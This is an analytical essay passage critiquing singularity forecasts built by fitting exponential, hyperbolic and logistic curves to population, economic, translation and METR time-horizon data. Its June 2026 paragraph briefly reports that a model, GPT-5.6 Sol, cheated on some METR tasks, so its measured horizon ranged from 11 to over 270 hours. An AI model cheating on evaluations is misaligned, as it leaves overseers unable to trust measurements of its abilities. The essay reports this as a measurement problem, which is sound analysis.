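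Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same list of evolutionary turning points. Modis collected the list from various sources and assigned each turning point a jump in complexity, assuming that the jump was larger the sooner the next one followed. A logistic curve fitted the total best, with the present about halfway up, so change should slow from here. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Both readings are possible because the first half of a logistic curve looks much like an exponential, and a list of past events cannot include the second half. Modis replied by criticizing Kurzweil's method and questioning whether the data were independent. Independence matters because several lists that repeat the same well-known events count as one piece of evidence.

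Modis calculated complexity from the spacing of the events, so anyone who lists recent events more densely will also find complexity rising faster. Sandberg warned that people have more information about recent times and that nearby events seem more dramatic. People can also easily pick events that fit their expectations, consciously or not.

These habits can make history appear to accelerate when it doesn't. Suppose that equally important events happen at a steady rate, but the chance that an author lists one is inversely proportional to its age. The author will list about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. A typical list might have events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it was written. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so a fit to the list would put the singularity in the year of writing, even if that year were 1800.

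Real lists may not follow this rule exactly, and Meyer's converges more than two centuries after he compiled it. Technological change may really have accelerated, but a list made this way would show acceleration even if it hadn't, so the list is weak evidence of acceleration. A better list would use a definition of a milestone fixed in advance and sources from many periods.

### How much do the ancient figures show?

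Estimates of population and output avoid the problem of choosing events, but they may not show a smooth acceleration. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) that ancient output figures are partly guesswork and that a few separate jumps in the growth rate would fit the record about as well as one continuous curve.

Roodman's account of his data supports the first objection. Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is partly because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database he used puts the uncertainty at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Most dates before 1500 have no estimate of income per head, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that it rose and fell with population. As a result, income per head in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although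 historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. The assumption also builds into the data some of the link between size and prosperity that then appears in the fitted model.

A different data source would even have changed whether income appeared to rise or fall. Maddison estimates that world income per head fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, while the method of the economist Brad De Long, which supplied most of Hanson's data, has it rising from $404 to $494. Hanson's oldest figures are even less reliable. One is a published estimate of a population of half a million between one million and 500,000 BCE, but Roodman noticed that multiplying the area and population density behind this estimate gives 9.65 million.

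Small percentage errors can also become large ones when a model subtracts one estimate from another. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses the surplus, which is income per head above subsistence, and bases its starting value on Maddison's income estimate of $444 for the year 1. With Maddison's subsistence level of $400, the surplus is $44. A subsistence level 10% higher would reduce the surplus to about $4.

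One commenter on Garfinkel's post, evidently Roodman, argued that any curve can fit any data if the error is left unspecified. In the commenter's view, researchers must state how large the errors may be and how they arise before claiming that jumps fit as well as a hyperbola. Roodman's equation specifies both, and he gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones to allow for their uncertainty. But the commenter also conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than ordinary argument.

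Because Roodman specified the errors in his model, he could test the second objection. He fitted the model to the data before a given date, simulated the following years and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, as Garfinkel's jumps would imply. Since 1990, four results in a row have been low. Roodman concluded that his equation is not flexible enough to accommodate the industrial revolution.

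A different reply accepts the recent slowdown and explains it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over 10,000 years. Theories in which the economy produces its own ideas can explain both if they include the fall in birth rates. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if new ideas become harder to find, the number of people looking for them must grow exponentially to keep economic growth steady, so it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. In earlier times, extra output also led to more people, who found more ideas. This loop produced the acceleration, and it weakened once richer families had fewer children.

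This explanation accounts well for the past, but it removes most of the support for a date extrapolated from the curve. Growth should accelerate again only if something else turns output into more researchers. Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible candidate, but the record since 10,000 BCE contains no information about when machines will be able to do research.

In the table below, the dates for the 2018 hyperbolas, Kremer and Meyer come from the calculations above.

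| Author or work | Data | Curve | Date | Assumption that drives the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* | World population | Hyperbola | About 2045 | Growth per head stays proportional to population |
| *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* | World output | Hyperbola | About 1979 | Growth stays proportional to output |
| Kremer | Population, one million BCE to 1960 | Growth rate rises as population to the power 1.22 | About 2007, from growth in 1968 | More output keeps producing more people, who have more ideas |
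| Hanson | Output, two million BCE to 2000 | Three exponentials | 1976 to 2120 | The next mode resembles the earlier ones |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Hyperbola with random shocks | Median of 2047 ± 16 years | Growth returns to the long-run curve |
| Meyer | Four upswings | Each gap about 0.4 of the last | About 2180 | The fraction stays the same |
| Hawkins | Five mindsteps | Each gap a quarter of the last | 2053 | The fraction stays the same |
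| Kurzweil | Modis's turning points | Exponential | No pole | The rate of major shifts keeps doubling |
| Modis | The same turning points | Logistic | Midpoint at about the present | Complexity has a ceiling |

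## Can measures of AI progress be fitted to a date?

Some forecasters fit curves to measurements of AI itself instead of population or economic output. Cam Pedersen's February 2026 essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is part satire and part demonstration. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five such measurements and got a date of Tuesday, 18 July 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. He called the exercise "unhinged", but he also published tests that show where the date comes from.

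### Five series and one peak

Pedersen's first series is the scores of language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The second is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a dollar buys from a model. The others are the time between releases of leading models, the number of papers on "emergent" AI behaviour posted to the arXiv archive in the previous twelve months, and the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes. He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the curve

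x(t) = k/(t_s − t) + c

where t_s is the pole. The numbers k and c can differ from one series to another.

A pooled fit uses the single pole that gives the smallest total error across all five series. Pedersen found that the best pole was always the latest date in the search range, because a hyperbola with a distant pole is almost a straight line. For example, halfway through a five-year rise from 0 to 1, a straight line is at 0.5. A hyperbola is at 0.33 if its pole comes five years after the end of the data, 0.487 if it comes 95 years after, and 0.499 if it comes 995 years after. If the data lie close to a line, moving the pole later keeps improving the fit slightly, so the search returns the latest date the forecaster allowed.

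Pedersen therefore searched each series separately for a date, using R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve explains. If R² rose to a peak at some date and then fell, he treated that date as a real signal. Only the count of papers on emergence had a peak. He described the other four series as better fitted by a line. However, Copilot's share of code has only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through any two points.

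Pedersen then removed each series in turn. Removing the paper count moved the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any one of the others left it unchanged. The date therefore depends only on the paper count, though press accounts presented it as based on all five series. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, by up to 1.2 percentage points, Pedersen corrected them, ran the fit again and got the same date to the millisecond. The date stayed the same because the models' exam scores do not affect it, so the result is not evidence that the forecast is robust.

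Pedersen also gave a 95% interval, which he found by moving the pole in each direction until the fit became significantly worse. Like the margin on the 1960 date, this interval assumes that the curve is a hyperbola. It may also be too narrow, because each value of the paper count covers twelve months, so values less than a year apart include some of the same papers.

### A peak does not require a pole

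Pedersen took the peak as evidence that the paper count is approaching a pole. But his test only compares hyperbolas with one another and with a straight line, so any series that clearly bends upwards can pass it, including an exponential, which has no pole. In this invented example, the exponential doubles every three years and the hyperbola is 36/(12 − t) − 2.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
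|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 11 | 12.70 | 34.00 |
| 12 | 16.00 | no value |

The curves differ by at most about 1% up to year 6, so applying Pedersen's test to the exponential would give a peak near year 12. Repeating the test with data from years 3 to 9 would move the peak to about year 15, and the date would keep getting later for as long as the exponential continued. A hyperbolic fit is therefore evidence for a pole only if it is better than an exponential fit as well as a linear one.

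The choice of scale also affected which series could pass. Pedersen used the logarithm of tokens per dollar, because the raw figures span five orders of magnitude and one cheap model, Gemini Flash, would have dominated the fit. He did not take the logarithm of the paper count. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so if both series had grown exponentially, his procedure would have found a pole for the papers and a straight line for the tokens.

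This undermines his main conclusion, that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. A straight line across five orders of magnitude represents nearly 17 doublings, which is hardly constant improvement in the ordinary sense. MMLU cannot show lasting acceleration either, because no model can score more than 100%. The corrected scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are 88.3% and 91.8%, a difference of only 3.5 points, but o1 made 30% fewer errors. Pedersen warned that a hyperbola is the wrong shape for a series near its ceiling. His curve can only bend upwards as it rises towards a pole, so a series that is levelling off will also look "linear" in his test.

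His choice of series is also a problem. He used the failure of the pooled fit to justify looking for peaks in individual series, which left him with the only one that gave a date. Suppose a series with no real curvature has a one in ten chance of peaking within the search range. If the four series that could have peaked were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one doing so. Pedersen suggested that a proper study would add five more series, such as purchases of computing power and researchers' salaries, which would raise the chance to 61%. Adding series would therefore make a spurious date more likely unless the forecaster decided beforehand which ones to trust.

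Even if the number of papers about emergence is really accelerating, AI progress may not be the cause. The count also rises when more people work in AI, when each of them publishes more papers, and when "emergent" becomes a fashionable word. Dividing the count by the total number of AI papers would largely remove the first two effects, but Pedersen used the raw count.

Pedersen described the pole as the time by which the trend must break, either because something qualitatively new happens or because the excitement levels off. One of these has to happen eventually, whether or not a singularity is near. He also proposed that by then people will have lost the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines. His evidence included the 1.1 million layoffs announced in 2025, of which employers explicitly attributed over 55,000 (about 5%) to AI. The fit used none of this evidence, and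 a count of papers does not measure anyone's ability to make decisions. As Pedersen acknowledged, the date means little unless excitement among researchers is a leading indicator of something else.

### One new model a day

One parody forecast derives a date from the gaps between model releases. It plots the numbered GPT models that OpenAI released after GPT-4 and extends the curve, which reaches one new model a day in September 2032 and one a second by 2048. The forecast places the singularity "presumably" somewhere between those dates.

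On the curve, the gap between releases shrinks from a day to a second in 15 or 16 years. That takes about 16 halvings, or roughly one a year. A gap that keeps halving never reaches zero, so the date depends entirely on the threshold. A threshold of one release an hour would give about 2037.

If the gap instead fell by the same number of days each year, releases per year would follow a hyperbola, as population does when 1/N falls linearly. Pedersen inverted his release series so that shorter gaps gave higher values. If he did this by reversing the scale rather than taking reciprocals, the straight line he found, with "no pole", implies a pole in releases per year.

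Reaching one release a day would show little about what the models could do. OpenAI could reach that rate by giving every small update a new version number, and a major advance released under an old name would not count. The parody had to leave out GPT-4.1 because it appeared after GPT-4.5.

### One second per word

*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, published by Translated, uses a measure more clearly connected to ability. Time to Edit is the time a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine translation, divided by the number of words. Translated, which sells translation services, collected over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds, and at that rate would reach 1 second in around five years, or about 2028. Translated chose one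 second because its best translators take about that long per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

The threshold has a practical meaning, but the date depends on assuming a straight-line fall. If the time fell by a constant percentage each year instead, the same two figures would put it at one second in about 2032. The straight line also cannot continue for long after 2028, because it reaches zero seconds in about 2033.

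Translated hypothesised that each further step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources, and that the decline had been so steady because computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms had all been growing fast enough to supply them. If so, the decline should slow when any of these stops keeping pace. *The path to signularity is not linear*, from Logrus Global, another language company, objected to the linear extrapolation and argued that progress will get increasingly hard. The two companies may agree about the difficulty and differ only on whether resources will keep up.

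A more serious problem is that Translated left sentences that translators did not change out of the average, because it judged that they give no information about editing time. A better translation system produces more of these sentences, so the average can miss real progress. Suppose all sentences are the same length, and half need no changes and take one second per word to check, while the rest take three. The average is two seconds per word, but Translated's method gives three. If the system improves until 80% of sentences need no changes, the true average falls to 1.4 seconds, while the published figure stays at three. Leaving these sentences out also makes the one-second threshold hard to interpret, because the threshold describes sentences that need no changes, which the average excludes.

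Other exclusions have the opposite effect. The company dropped sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, which removes some of the hardest cases, and it used only six languages, all with plentiful data and good machine translation. It judged that changes in its editing software and in translators' work had negligible effects. Outsiders have little to compare its figures with, because published estimates of translation speed vary widely and researchers have mostly neglected revision speed.

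If Time to Edit reached one second, professionals would be able to correct machine translations in these languages about as fast as they check good human ones, but the machine's errors could still be more common or more harmful. When Translated published its trend, machine translations had about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with about 10 after a top translator's review.

The company's wider claim relies on the argument that translation requires an accurate model of reality, so solving it comes close to general intelligence. The trend does not test this argument. Translated (2022) referred at one point to "the singularity in translation", but MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022) defined the singularity as the time when AI will equal human intelligence. PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*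 went further, although Translated had written that machines "won't ever replace humans". The prediction was still circulating in March 2026, when OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) implied a date of 2030 instead of 2028.

### Waves that level off

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, expected AI development to slow down. They assumed that it comes in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve, and added the waves together:

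L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave, aᵢ is the amount it eventually adds, mᵢ is the year of fastest growth and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The formula was fitted to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the first wave peaked in 1957 and added 15 systems, and the second peaked in 1993 and added 63. The third, based on deep learning, is projected to peak in 2024 and eventually add 1,665.

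Jin and colleagues treat a wave as over two standard deviations after its peak, when it is about 97% complete. This puts the end of the third wave in 2040. A separate fit to the number of AI papers on arXiv gives 2036. They concluded that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.

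The data end before the third wave's peak. The fitted wave was only 42% complete in 2023, so its ceiling is an extrapolation. The paper also fits separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between them, and these show how uncertain the ceiling is. Leaving aside the starting constants, the three curves add up to about 768 systems in 2023, close to the 771 given by the curve for the total. But they level off at a combined 1,255 systems, nearly 500 fewer than the 1,743 at which the curve for the total levels off.

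Jin and colleagues also tested a formula like the one Johansen and Sornette used, with waves that speed up towards a critical date, at which the formula breaks down. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra adjustable numbers, so lower scores are better. On the total number of systems, the series behind the main forecast, the stacked logistic curves, which level off, barely beat the formula with a critical date, scoring 168.55 against 168.88. The logistic curves had a much smaller average percentage error, though (3.4% against 15.4%), and they did clearly better on the academic systems.

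A single exponential did far worse, scoring 443.68, and the authors took this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. The comparison is unfair because the exponential had to fit three waves with one curve, while the logistic model had a separate curve for each. It also does not show that the third wave is levelling off. The authors did not hold back any years to test their predictions. Their "cross-validation" consisted of fitting the same kind of curve to other data, including internet users and transistors on graphics chips, both of which they expect to approach saturation after 2035.

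One of these additional fits already looks doubtful. It puts the fastest growth in papers on language processing in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November, although the study describes the growth of large language models since 2020 as explosive.

The fits to paper counts can be tested well before 2034. Jin and colleagues' curve implies that the number of new AI papers each year will have fallen to half its peak by about April 2030. Pedersen's curve implies that the yearly count of papers on emergence, excluding the constant c, will double between February 2026 and that date. The two forecasts concern different sets of papers, but both could be right only if papers on emergence made up a rapidly growing share of a shrinking literature.

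Neither result would settle whether a singularity was near. The number of notable systems could fall because a few companies were investing in fewer, much more capable ones. The formula also cannot predict the next breakthrough. Jin and colleagues added a new logistic curve for each past wave and expect another wave eventually, but their fit to the third wave does not indicate when the next will come.

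Measuring what AI systems can do avoids some of these problems. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, using data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolating these horizons greatly overestimates what AI can do on real research tasks. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much of the work inside a laboratory is less clear-cut.

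## How can data tell an exponential from a hyperbola or an S-curve?

METR's time horizons are a useful series for comparing growth curves, because they put models released since 2019 on one scale, human working time. Forecasts, including the scenario *AI 2027*, rely heavily on them. People have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves to the series since METR first published it.

### From task results to a time horizon

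METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Skilled contractors attempt most of them, and METR sets each task's length to the geometric mean of their successful times. It estimates the length of the remaining tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

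An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance for a 48-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These values are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

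This curve is S-shaped, but it describes how one model's success varies with task length. To measure progress over time, METR plots the logarithms of leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, which amounts to fitting an exponential.

In a January note, one of the method's main developers warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons (METR, 2026). The developer also stressed that a time horizon is a rough measure of the difficulty of tasks, not of how long an AI can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

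### The hyperbola of August 2025

In August 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 argued in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that the horizons were heading for a pole. The idea came from condensed matter physics, where some quantities grow without limit near a critical point. The proposed formula was

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q

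where H is the time horizon, t₁ is the pole, A sets the scale and q is an exponent. The 1960 population formula has the same form, with an exponent close to 1. Valentin2026 fitted the curve with five exponents:

| Exponent q | Pole | Time between a one-month horizon and the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | About 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
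| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

With an exponent of 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. Higher exponents reduced it further, so later poles fit the data better. Valentin2026 nevertheless capped the exponent at 3, partly because exponents of this kind in physics are usually around 1. The other reason was a suggestion attributed to Nikola Jurkovic of METR, that a model able to do month-long tasks with 80% success could do any cognitive task, so the pole should follow within a few months. A commenter, evidently Jurkovic, replied that he had not meant this.

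Another user, gjm, read the published code and found an error in the comparison with the exponential. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for a model with a measured horizon of 4 minutes, and 124 minutes for one with a measured horizon of 120. Both errors are 4 minutes on raw values, but in log space, where errors count as ratios, the first is a factor of two and the second about 3%. A curve fitted to logarithms is therefore more accurate on short horizons and less accurate on long ones than a curve fitted to raw values. Valentin2026 compared the two curves' squared errors without allowing for this, so the exponential was bound to look bad.

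When gjm fitted the exponential to raw values as well, its total squared error was 0.107, lower than both figures gjm gave for the hyperbola with an exponent of 2 (0.141 in a first comment and 0.209 in a fuller analysis). The gap was larger when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms, with an error of about 1.3 for the exponential and 6.9 for the hyperbola. Valentin2026 checked the code, replied "you are completely right" and put a correction at the top of the post. METR had already found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line for models released between early 2019 and March 2025.

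The exponential won this comparison, but that did not establish that growth would stay exponential. gjm also tried a double exponential, exp(exp(b(t − t₀)) − c), whose doubling time keeps shrinking although it never reaches a pole. It looked almost the same as the ordinary exponential and had a very similar error, but predicted much faster growth. An S-curve looked equally good and had a smaller error, yet predicted much slower growth. gjm concluded that an exponential was a decent tool for the short term and advised extreme caution beyond that.

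### What later models showed

The curves with exponents 1, 2 and 3 have failed. Their poles, the dates at which they predicted an infinite horizon, have passed, and METR's horizon for the best public model was about five hours in November 2025 and about a working week a year later. The pole for exponent 3 fell two days after the date in the 1960 population forecast, a coincidence that Valentin2026 had pointed out.

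The other curves can also be compared with later measurements. In the table below, each hyperbola's scale is set by the time it takes to go from a one-month horizon (167 working hours) to its pole. The first exponential is gjm's, which doubles every 137 days. The second starts from the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and doubles every 89 days, so it is based on slightly later data.

| Curve | Early February 2026 | Early September 2026 | June 2027 |
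|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, exponent 2 | 21 hours | Pole passed | Pole passed |
| Hyperbola, exponent 3 | 10 hours | 580 hours | Pole passed |
| Hyperbola, exponent 4 | 8 hours | 83 hours | Pole passed |
| Hyperbola, exponent 5 | 7 hours | 48 hours | 3,900 hours |
| Exponential, 137 days | 6 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Exponential, 89 days | 9 hours | 49 hours | 410 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours | About 40 hours | |

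The February measurement is of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model available six months after the argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Every curve in the February column falls inside that interval, so the measurement could not settle the argument.

The data point for September 2026 is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. That is well above gjm's exponential, although that curve was the better fit in 2025. It is close to both the faster exponential and the hyperbola with an exponent of 5, which Valentin2026 had considered implausible. Those two curves differ by only an hour in September 2026 but almost tenfold by June 2027. Telling them apart then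 would require tasks that take people from a few months to two years.

Changes in METR's tasks may explain some of the gap between gjm's curve and the later figures. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and extended it again in November. The January change alone raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

Cotra, who now works at METR, tested the trend more cleanly by publishing a forecast beforehand. On 14 January 2026 she noted that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March she judged the forecast much too conservative. A horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, would be near the top of her range and would be evidence that growth is faster than the trend since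 2019. It would not show whether growth is exponential at a higher rate or the rate itself keeps rising.

### Penalties for extra parameters

The S-curve's smaller error is not surprising, because it has four adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. The usual way to allow for this is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, the score that Jin and colleagues used for their waves of AI systems:

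AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the curve, and L is how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. When the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread throughout, the score becomes n ln(SSE) + 2k plus a constant, where n is the number of observations and SSE is the total squared error.

Suppose a forecaster fits curves to twelve data points and compares them by the Akaike information criterion, where a lower score is better. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it must reduce the squared error by more than about 15% to improve the score overall. An S-curve with two more parameters than the exponential needs a reduction of more than about 28%. The exponential and a hyperbola whose exponent is fixed in advance have two parameters each, so whichever has the smaller squared error scores better. If the forecaster tries five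 exponents and keeps the best, the exponent is in effect a third parameter.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this criterion to explain why simplicity helps prediction. Observations combine a real pattern with noise. A flexible family of curves can fit the noise too, so its best-fitting member matches the old data better than it will match new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had shown that, under certain conditions, each parameter inflates the logarithm of L by about one unit on average. Subtracting one unit per parameter corrects for this inflation and estimates how well the curve will predict. Forster and Sober argued that a forecaster can therefore prefer simpler curves without assuming that nature is simple.

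Akaike's result applies to new data of the same kind as the old. A model released in 2028 falls outside the 2019 to 2025 data, and the mechanism behind progress may have changed by then. The simple version of the formula also assumes independent errors. METR's errors are not independent because it tests the models on largely the same tasks, so a wrong estimate of how long one task takes can distort many models' horizons at once.

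A more direct check is to test a fit on data withheld from it, as Hanson and Roodman did with their growth models. In a March study of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) did this for the curve relating success to task length. It removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curve and predicted each model's results on the missing family. The version with a single slope, β, for all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently added more noise than information, as one would expect from Forster and Sober's argument. The single-slope version also lowers the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from twelve hours to a little over eight.

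A more flexible curve can also pass such a test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It used a spline, a smooth curve assembled from short pieces, which predicted hidden results better than METR's standard method. Penalties for complexity and a preference for simple curves are guides to which curve will predict well, but a test on unseen data can outweigh them. Hiding tasks only tests predictions about other tasks, so to test a growth curve, a forecaster has to hide the results of later AI systems or wait for new systems.

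### When would the horizon reach a working month?

Even among exponentials, the choice of data can move a date by more than a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, at 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long, which takes almost exactly five doublings. METR published three doubling times, depending on where the fit begins:

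| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |

The starting value is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the upper end gives April 2027 and the lower end January 2028. The table also predates a correction in March 2026, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction in the starting value would delay the dates by one to two months, not counting any change in the doubling times.

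The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon. If that ratio persists, a forecast that requires 80% success falls more than three doublings later than one that requires 50%. Those doublings would take about ten months at the fastest rate and almost two years at the slowest.

According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours in early September 2026 to 167 hours in about April 2027. That date falls between the first two in the table, but it is based on a different set of tasks.

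### Is the curve bending?

Some people argued in 2026 that growth would slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can expand this training much faster than its total computing budget while the share is small, but once the share is large, the two have to grow at similar rates.

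This argument explains why growth would slow, which a curve alone cannot do. But it predicts a return to a slower exponential, not the ceiling that an S-curve needs. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

A ceiling is very hard to estimate before growth slows. METR considers an S-curve a poor fit because the time horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and it warns that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. If an exponential predicts a horizon of 12 hours for a model, a logistic curve with the same early growth predicts 10.7 hours with a ceiling of 100 hours, and 11.9 hours with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. The interval around the measurement runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish either curve from the exponential.

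Showing that growth is speeding up is nearly as hard. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that, with such a wide interval, the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. A separate METR study in November used an index of test results that Anthropic keeps for its own models. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR cautioned that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow.

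The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledged that the data from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same steady pace before and after it. He argued that results from unreleased models rule this out. Even if he is right, a change from one steady growth rate to a faster one is just one exponential followed by a steeper one. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, and one change in a year cannot show that it will. Outsiders also cannot fit the alternative curves themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

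### Where the measurements run out

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so no data constrained the far end of a strong model's curve. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Data had already been sparse at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* noted that leading models' time horizons rose from about one hour to four hours during 2025, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks.

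Results on easy tasks can distort a model's estimated horizon when that horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failing a few very easy tasks makes the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length than it would if the model had passed them all.

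The mistake that METR corrected in March worked in a similar way. Its software had penalised steep curves, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. This exaggerated the growth between them. Other reasonable choices in the March study also mostly reduced the newest horizons:

- Other shapes for the success curve reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
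- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public tasks.
- Allowing for errors in task lengths might cut Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, although METR considered this very uncertain.

METR thinks the longest tasks probably take less time than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. A correction that lowers only the latest points makes recent growth look slower, so the evidence for an upward bend depends partly on how METR treats a few long tasks. Most of the alternative analyses gave results within the published intervals, and METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of them.

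Cheating caused an even larger problem in June 2026. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. That range covers more than four and a half doublings, or over 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. This one measurement could therefore support either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

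*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, while models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. Longer tasks allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but they are the hardest to time, and METR has to estimate how long people would need for many of them.

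### Does an hour always count the same?

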